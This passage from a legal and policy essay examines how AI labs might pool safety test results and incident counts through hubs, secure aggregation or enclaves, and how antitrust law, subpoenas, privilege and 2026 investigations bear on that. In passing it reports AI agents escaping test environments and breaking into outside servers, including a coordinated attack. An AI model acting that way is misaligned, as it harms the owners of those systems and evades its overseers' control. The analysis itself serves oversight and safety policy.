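The labs might get around the limit by having each lab calculate its own failure rate and using the protocol to publish the average of the six, which would give every lab an equal weight of 17%, however many tests it ran. Lawyers could still dispute whether a rate far above the others dominates the average. The last condition would also remain in doubt, because each lab could subtract its own rate from the total.

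### The guidance disappears

Meeting these conditions no longer protects anyone, because the Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000 and contained safety zones of their own. Felstead reports that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as an FTC commissioner, has since become the FTC's chair.

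In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on such collaborations. The following month Felstead urged them to restore and update the old guidelines and add explicit protection for AI safety research.

Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the law, so an exchange that was lawful under the Sherman Act in 2022 is presumably still lawful. But a lab's lawyers can no longer point to a list of conditions and say that the pool meets them. They have to predict how an agency or a court would weigh the pool's benefits and harms, and few people have experience doing that for AI safety results.

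### How much the labs have to fear

In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic said that regulators should issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination current law permits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes the submission. Felstead, who wrote that paper and the 2026 article, thinks labs may avoid useful cooperation even if courts would allow it. He suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

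That explanation is possible, but the labs had other good reasons to keep their unreleased models from each other. A company can also cite competition law to withhold something it would rather keep secret anyway. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement three months after the collaboration guidelines were withdrawn, with the Forum's unspecified legal safeguards but no safety zone. So the legal uncertainty hasn't stopped the labs from sharing, though it may have limited what they share.

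Sharing most safety data probably carries little risk under competition law. Rivals can't use data on how often models broke out of their test environments to fix subscription prices. Engineers can learn what to repair from a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and customers benefit if all the companies make the repair. Under the rule of reason, such benefits count in the labs' favor.

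The case is weaker for results that show how advanced an unreleased model is. A lab that learns from the pool that it alone has crossed a danger threshold can release its next model later without losing ground to rivals, or charge more for it. Some people would welcome the delay for safety reasons, but a competition lawyer would notice that the lab had learned from the pool how little competitive pressure it faced.

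Agreeing on how to respond to the total would be legally riskier than sharing it. Felstead discusses a scheme in which labs tell one another when a model fails a safety test and then all pause development until they have fixed the problem. He thinks it might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Sherman Act was written to prevent. If six labs promised to pause whenever three of them had crossed a threshold, hiding which three wouldn't help, because the harm to competition would come from the promise. The labs would face less legal risk if they published the count and each decided alone how to respond.

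### Laws and letters that could help

Two existing laws might cover part of a pool. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple that amount. Its definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information, which fits pooled test scores quite well but would be harder to apply to incidents among a lab's ordinary users. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a coordinated pause unless Congress amended it.

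The other is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an exemption from competition law for companies that exchange signs of cyber threats or ways to defend against them. A description of how a model broke into a server might qualify, but a total such as 12 incidents probably wouldn't, since nobody could use it to recognize or block an attack. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording covers certain AI research, but he would prefer that Congress say so explicitly.

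EU law wouldn't give the labs a simple list of conditions either. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take into account how commercially sensitive, old and aggregated the information is. An EU regulation also favors joint research, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes its statement that such work is most likely to bring progress if the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Six labs that each contribute the same kind of count don't obviously meet that description. They would do better to argue that no lab can learn the industry's failure rate by itself.

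In the United States, the labs could also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it comments on a specific plan before the companies carry it out. Felstead considers this more burdensome than general guidance. But a review would suit a protocol or an enclave rather well, because the labs could send the department the program and show exactly which figures each lab would receive. A hub could only promise that its staff would follow the rules about what to share.

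The department would probably also want to know about the meetings beforehand. To agree on what counts as an incident, the labs' employees would have to discuss real examples, and encryption would not limit what they tell each other there. The labs could leave most of this work to outside evaluators, or have a competition lawyer attend the meetings and stop any talk of prices, release dates or unreleased models.

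## What courts and regulators can still demand

In all three designs, a lab that joins a pool keeps its own test records and incident count. A court or regulator with jurisdiction over the lab can order it to hand these over, however well the pool protects its data. Cryptography and sealed hardware only prevent a second readable copy from existing elsewhere.

Avoiding that copy gives the labs some protection. In an American lawsuit, lawyers can demand documents from outsiders with a subpoena, which carries a court's authority. One subpoena to a hub could obtain all six labs' results. The hub might have little money for lawyers, and it would have less reason than the labs to contest the release of each page. Lawyers could also question its staff under oath about transcripts they had read and since deleted.

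| Design | Who holds readable results | Who can receive an order | What they could hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hub | Each lab has its own, and the hub has everyone's | The labs, the hub and its staff | Labs: their own records. Hub: all six labs' results and its notes on them |
| Secure aggregation | Each lab has its own | The labs and the server operators | Labs: their own records. Operators: disguised numbers, the total, and logs of who took part |
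| Sealed hardware | Each lab has its own, and the program reads them all while it runs | The labs, the machine's host and whoever receives the findings | Labs: their own records. Host: encrypted files and logs. Recipients: the findings |

Joining a pool can also leave a lab with more to hand over. A subpoena for documents normally reaches only documents that exist, so a lab that has never counted its incidents has no count to produce. To contribute to a total, the lab has to search its records and write down a number, which is then stored in readable form on its own computers.

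### Orders that could undo the encryption

Suppose lab C had 7 incidents and investigators want to learn the number, but C is abroad or is fighting their order. They might try to get it from the other participants.

If C split its count between two servers, a court could order both operators to hand over their pieces, which add up to C's count. The assumption that one honest server is enough to protect C fails here, because even an honest operator obeys court orders. The operators can avoid this problem by adding each piece to a running sum as it arrives and then deleting the piece. Investigators with an order the next day could get only the two sums, which reveal nothing beyond the total of 12. Choosing operators in different countries would also force investigators to go through several courts, although many governments have treaties to collect evidence for each other.

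Masks have the same weakness, because a court that obtained A's message could order the other three labs to produce the masks they share with A. The labs should therefore delete their masks after each round.

Deletion doesn't protect a lab if a court orders all the others to disclose their counts. With the counts from A, B and D, the court can subtract them from the total to get C's. Those three labs can't sensibly delete their own counts, and all four joined to learn the total. Only adding noise to the total or reporting it more coarsely would protect C. The court would get C's count without the underlying records, but a lawyer who knows that C had seven incidents can request the file on each one.

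Investigators could also seek an order requiring server operators to keep the labs' pieces from the next round. US courts have issued similar orders. In 2007 a federal judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search engine for file sharing, to start keeping user data that its servers had held only in temporary memory. TorrentSpy blocked American visitors instead. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and others. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

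It is harder to make a company write new software. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would disable some of the protections on a dead gunman's iPhone and help the FBI unlock it. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so no higher court settled the question. In Germany in 2003, a court ordered the operators of AN.ON, an anonymity service that passed web traffic through several servers, to record visits to one site. The operators added a recording function, which a user noticed in the published source code. A higher court later ruled the order unlawful.

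Labs that use an enclave would notice a change like AN.ON's before they sent anything, because the altered program would have a different hash. If a server ran outside an enclave, they couldn't tell whether its operator had kept pieces it promised to delete, which is a good reason to run the servers inside enclaves even if the labs only want a total. A court could in theory order the chip maker to vouch for a fake enclave, but there seems to be no public case of that.

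Even a server that holds only random numbers has a log of who sent them and when, which could matter in a dispute about what a lab knew. Senator Josh Hawley has accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew that its agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment of the Hugging Face attack didn't determine when OpenAI learned of it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. If a lab had entered an incident count in a pool on a given day, the log would suggest that it had searched its records by then, and investigators would ask what it found. The labs can make the log less revealing by all reporting on the same fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened.

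### Whose documents they are

US federal rules require companies in a lawsuit to produce relevant documents in their "possession, custody, or control". The same wording applies to subpoenas to people outside the lawsuit and to the FTC's demands for documents. A company can have control of a document even if somebody else holds it.

American courts disagree about what counts as control of a document. The federal appeals court that covers California asks whether the company has a legal right to obtain the document on demand. Under this test, it ruled in 1999 that an American accounting firm didn't have to produce records that its separate Swiss affiliate held about a trade association of citric acid makers. Some other courts, including many federal trial courts in New York, ask only whether the company has the practical ability to get the document.

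The wording of a hub's contract could therefore determine whose files an order reaches. If the contract lets C retrieve what it submitted, C controls the hub's copy. If it lets any member inspect another's submission, an order to A could also reach C's transcripts. The contract should give members a right to the hub's findings but not to each other's submissions.

A protocol makes it much simpler to decide who possesses or controls the data. Lab A has neither the right nor the practical ability to read Lab C's number, so it doesn't control the number under either test. A cloud provider possesses the encrypted files that labs upload to an enclave, but not the key. A court can order the provider to hand over the files, but the provider can't decrypt them.

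Deleting records can also breach a company's duty to preserve evidence. In the United States, this duty begins once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. If the company loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced, a federal judge can order measures to offset the harm to the opponent's case. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

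OpenAI and Anthropic surely now have a duty to preserve their records of the 2026 break-ins. They could probably still delete masks and random pieces after a computation, because each lab would keep its count and no information would be lost. A hub could likewise delete its copy of a transcript if the lab kept the original.

Deleting the notes that a hub or an enclave makes is harder to justify. A hub analyst may write down that two labs' incidents trace back to the same contractor, and that note may be the only record of the connection. A language model in an enclave might produce hundreds of pages of working notes before it prints a one-page result, and the enclave erases those notes when it shuts down. Someone suing the labs could argue that they had designed the system to destroy evidence. The labs would have a better answer if they had fixed the deletion schedule in advance for security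 reasons and each had kept an exact copy of everything it uploaded. Even then, a judge could order them to stop deleting the notes.

A hub that isn't a party to a lawsuit usually has no duty to preserve anything until it receives a subpoena. But a lab that controls the hub's copy has to tell the hub to keep it, and a right to retrieve submissions can count as control.

### What a lab can lose by sharing

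Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from courts and opponents, but not the facts they discuss. For example, a lab can withhold a lawyer's memo about whether a break-in was illegal, but it can't withhold the fact that the break-in happened just because it told a lawyer. An incident count is a fact, so it is unlikely to be privileged.

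Investigation reports fall in between. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, its lawyers had a security firm investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the firm's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Labs also have obvious business and safety reasons to investigate incidents, so they would struggle to claim they did so only for a lawsuit.

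A company usually loses privilege over a document if it voluntarily shows it to an outsider. Parties with a common legal interest, such as defendants planning a joint defense, are an exception. Six rivals that want to make their models safer don't clearly share a legal interest, and courts tend not to accept a commercial interest as enough. The companies can agree in a hub's contract that sharing doesn't waive privilege, but the contract doesn't bind a plaintiff who never signed it.

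Giving privileged material to the government carries the same risk. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that DC Comics could obtain documents that a lawyer, its opponent in another case, had given to federal prosecutors, even though the prosecutors had promised to keep them from private parties. Most other federal appeals courts also refuse to let someone waive privilege for the government alone. So if a lab gives a lawyer's analysis to a government institute acting as a hub, people suing the lab will probably get it as well. Labs should therefore send the hub facts but not legal advice.

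Trade secret law, by contrast, protects information only if its secrecy gives it economic value and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing its rights. But it loses them if it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to protect it, as the US Supreme Court explained in a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the government. A hub therefore needs confidentiality agreements with everyone who reads the results, including its contractors.

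A court can order a lab to disclose trade secrets, but their trade-secret status gives the lab grounds to ask for restrictions, such as letting only the opponent's outside lawyers read a document. A court can also cancel a subpoena that would expose the trade secret of someone outside the lawsuit, unless the party seeking the information shows a substantial need for it.

Secure aggregation avoids most of these problems, including waiver of privilege, because a lab never gives anybody a readable document. The total can still reveal some information, so the labs should agree to keep it confidential unless they intend to publish it. Uploading to an enclave should also count as a reasonable step to protect a secret, although an opponent could cite the published attacks on enclaves to dispute that.

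### Boston College's promise

A strict confidentiality agreement between labs and a hub may not keep the hub's files from a court. Boston College learned this through its oral history of the conflict in Northern Ireland. From 2001, its researchers interviewed former members of the IRA and of loyalist armed groups, promising that nobody would hear a recording until the speaker had died or agreed to release it. The college's contract with the project's director limited this promise to what American law allowed, but the forms that interviewees signed did not mention that limit.

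In 2011 British authorities investigating the IRA's 1972 murder of Jean McConville used a treaty on criminal investigations to request recordings from the United States, and the Justice Department subpoenaed the college. Two of the researchers went to court to protect their sources, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2012. The college separately objected to how much it had to hand over, and in 2013 the court cut the number of interviews from 85 to 11 because the rest weren't relevant enough.

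The court narrowed the order to 11 interviews on grounds of relevance, and the promise of secrecy didn't protect those 11. An AI hub would be in much the same position. It could ask a judge to narrow a demand, but it couldn't refuse a valid subpoena just because it had promised six labs to keep their results secret. A hub might do better than the college did in some cases, because a murder investigation is a stronger reason to break a promise than a commercial lawsuit, but labs can't know beforehand which kind of case will arise.

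If the interviewees alone had held the keys to their recordings, the college would have had nothing readable to hand over. Secure aggregation puts an intermediary in the same position, and no court has to approve it. A hub's staff have to read the results to be useful, so a hub needs a law to protect it.

### Laws that protect pooled safety data

In 2005 the US Congress created a legal privilege for reports of medical errors that hospitals and doctors send to federally listed "patient safety organizations", which combine the reports and look for common causes. The privilege also covers the organizations' analysis. It protects both from subpoenas in civil, criminal and administrative cases, in federal and state courts, and from public-records requests.

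The privilege has exceptions. A judge can allow disclosure in a criminal case after a private review, if the material contains evidence of a crime and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The material can also be released if every provider identified in it agrees. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting an error can use it in some circumstances. Most importantly, the privilege doesn't cover a patient's medical record or anything else that exists separately from the reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to a safety organization.

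A similar law for AI would protect a lab's report to a hub and the hub's analysis of it, but labs would still have to produce the original transcripts. The law would remove a hub's main legal disadvantage compared with a protocol, which is that investigators can easily demand the hub's readable copies and its staff's conclusions.

The closest existing law for AI labs is probably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Besides its exemption from competition law, it shields companies from lawsuits over the act of properly sharing information about cyber threats and defenses. What they share with the government is exempt from public-records laws, and giving it to the federal government doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection. Regulators mostly can't use the shared information to act against a company's lawful activities, but police and prosecutors can use it for certain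 purposes, including threats of death or serious injury, serious threats to children, identity fraud and espionage.

The Act protects labs much less than the patient-safety law protects hospitals. It covers only the sharing of information, so if a model broke into someone's server, the owner could still sue over the break-in. The Act creates no general privilege against subpoenas. Labs keep any existing privilege when they share information with the federal government, but the Act doesn't extend that rule to sharing with a rival lab or a private hub.

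The Act may also expire. It lapsed briefly during the fall 2025 government shutdown and again in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The latest extension runs only through December 11, 2026. Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that extension in the bill (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

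The Treasury Department's Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities, already depends on whether the Act is renewed. Federal News Network quotes industry groups that called the program "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. Those groups were lobbying for renewal, but a company's lawyers would reasonably hesitate to let it share information under a law that might expire in a week.

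Public-records laws matter only if a government body holds the results. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which should cover most of what a lab would submit. State universities are usually subject to state records laws, so journalists or rivals could request the labs' results from one that runs a hub. If the university only ran a server for secure aggregation, it would hold only random numbers.

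California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these reports, and certain reports from employees, from public records requests. The exemption doesn't protect developers or employees if a court demands the reports, and state officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

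From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, combined summary of the incidents each year, so the state is setting up its own compulsory hub. But the state's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It includes, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, but would probably exclude most of the break-ins during tests.

### The inquiries of 2026

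The labs' fear of investigators became much more concrete in 2026. On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the probe had begun that summer. On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

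Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from an unnamed source that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make top executives testify. It is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so it may compare the labs' records with what they told customers. A lab's count of its incidents would be useful for that, whether it was made for a pool or for the lab itself.

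The investigation also threatens outside evaluators. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it covers METR, and Curi's source expected third-party AI organizations to receive demands later. METR is the organization that most resembles a hub, and it has received confidential information from Google and Meta as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. It isn't publicly clear what the FTC wants from METR, but a broad demand could reach material from labs that hadn't received demands of their own, a possibility that labs have worried about.

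Material that the FTC obtains this way isn't open to the public, but the agency can give it to Congress, share it with other law enforcement bodies, and use it in court.

A safety forum and an enforcer can easily overlap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that labs report test results, incidents and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contributed would receive anything back. The paper listed the FTC among the US bodies that might be relevant. A lab that followed the proposal might have voluntarily reported its near misses to the FTC two years before the agency began demanding documents about incidents.

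Hawley wrote to OpenAI on September 9 as chairman of a Senate subcommittee. He asked 16 questions and wanted answers and records by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. One request covered every time the company's agents had ever compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system. The letter isn't a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline to answer, but Senate committees can issue one. Congress also doesn't consider itself bound by attorney-client privilege.

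Hawley drew on METR's assessment for his letter, including its findings about how the agents coordinated the attack. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI had let outsiders read its records, and their public findings helped him decide what to ask for next. A hub that publishes useful findings will sometimes help investigators decide what to ask its members for, even if nobody subpoenas the hub. Publishing only a total gives investigators less information.

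OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks.

The European Commission has the clearest power to ask labs for numbers. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. Accounts of those requests conflict. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes such requests as legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24 and gives their title as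 "Simple request for information".

Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request from the Commission, but the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. A formal decision puts more pressure on them. If the same distinction applies to the August requests, the labs could have declined to answer but could have been fined for a misleading reply. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

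On November 6 the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. The labs had already reported some incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A secure aggregation protocol would hide each lab's incident count from its rivals, but the Commission can still ask each lab for its count and add them up.

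Whether the AI Act covers tests is disputed. A Commission official said that the rules wouldn't apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts legal fights over this reading. If the official is right, the Act doesn't cover near misses that stayed inside the test environment. A lab might share information about these near misses with rivals, unless sharing it made it easier for someone else to demand that information.

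The Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply it to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain from labs, and to ask only for what they strictly need. Authorities can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and people must still give evidence in criminal cases. But the duty binds regulators and those who work with them, so it wouldn't protect the same information if a private American hub held it.

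Information from a pool can also trigger a legal duty to report. If a hub told lab C that one of its test runs contained a break-in that C had missed, C might have to notify the AI Office without undue delay. In October, according to Curi, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and fix incidents immediately. The Frontier Model Forum feared that duties like these would discourage sharing. If C received only a total of 12, it would have nothing specific enough to report, which would suit C's lawyers but may leave the owner of the server unaware of the break-in.

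### The case against a shield

The owner of that server would have good reason to oppose new legal protection for labs. A company whose systems a model has broken into needs to know what the model read or copied, and may need the lab's records to prove its losses. The public also has an interest, because lawsuits and investigations are among the few things that make carelessness expensive for a lab.

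Representative Greg Casar made a related complaint about the METR and Redwood investigation, writing to OpenAI that letting "hand-picked investigators" in for six days under supervision "is not public release". Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that OpenAI gave House members only some of the incident logs they had requested, and a week late. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If Congress can't get the logs now, a law that let labs report their worst incidents to a private hub and refuse to discuss them elsewhere would make matters worse.

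Florida's courts have already considered this question for hospitals. In 2004 the state's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors. A hospital later tried to withhold such records from a patient's family by claiming the federal patient-safety privilege. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the privilege didn't cover reports that Florida law required the hospital to keep. Otherwise, a hospital could have kept a required record secret by choosing where to file it.

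A narrow shield would answer much of the objection. If it covered only the hub's analysis and reports written for the hub, victims could still get the original transcripts and question the people involved, so they would lose nothing that would have existed without the pool. But they might badly want the analysis. If a hub worked out that one contractor's mistake had caused eleven break-ins at two labs, the shield would leave each victim to discover the connection alone, from one lab's records. A protected channel could also tempt labs to make fewer public disclosures like those OpenAI and Anthropic made in July.

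The US National Transportation Safety Board uses a compromise that keeps less from the public. It publishes its findings about plane crashes, but nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so lawyers have to prove the cause from the underlying facts. A bill introduced in the House on November 18 would create a similar board for major cyber incidents, called the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would look for root causes without assigning liability, and the bill includes rules on access to information and the protection of sensitive material. The board would have no power to regulate or punish. It could investigate a few serious break-ins well, but it would review only major incidents, so the labs would still need somewhere to compare their near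 misses.
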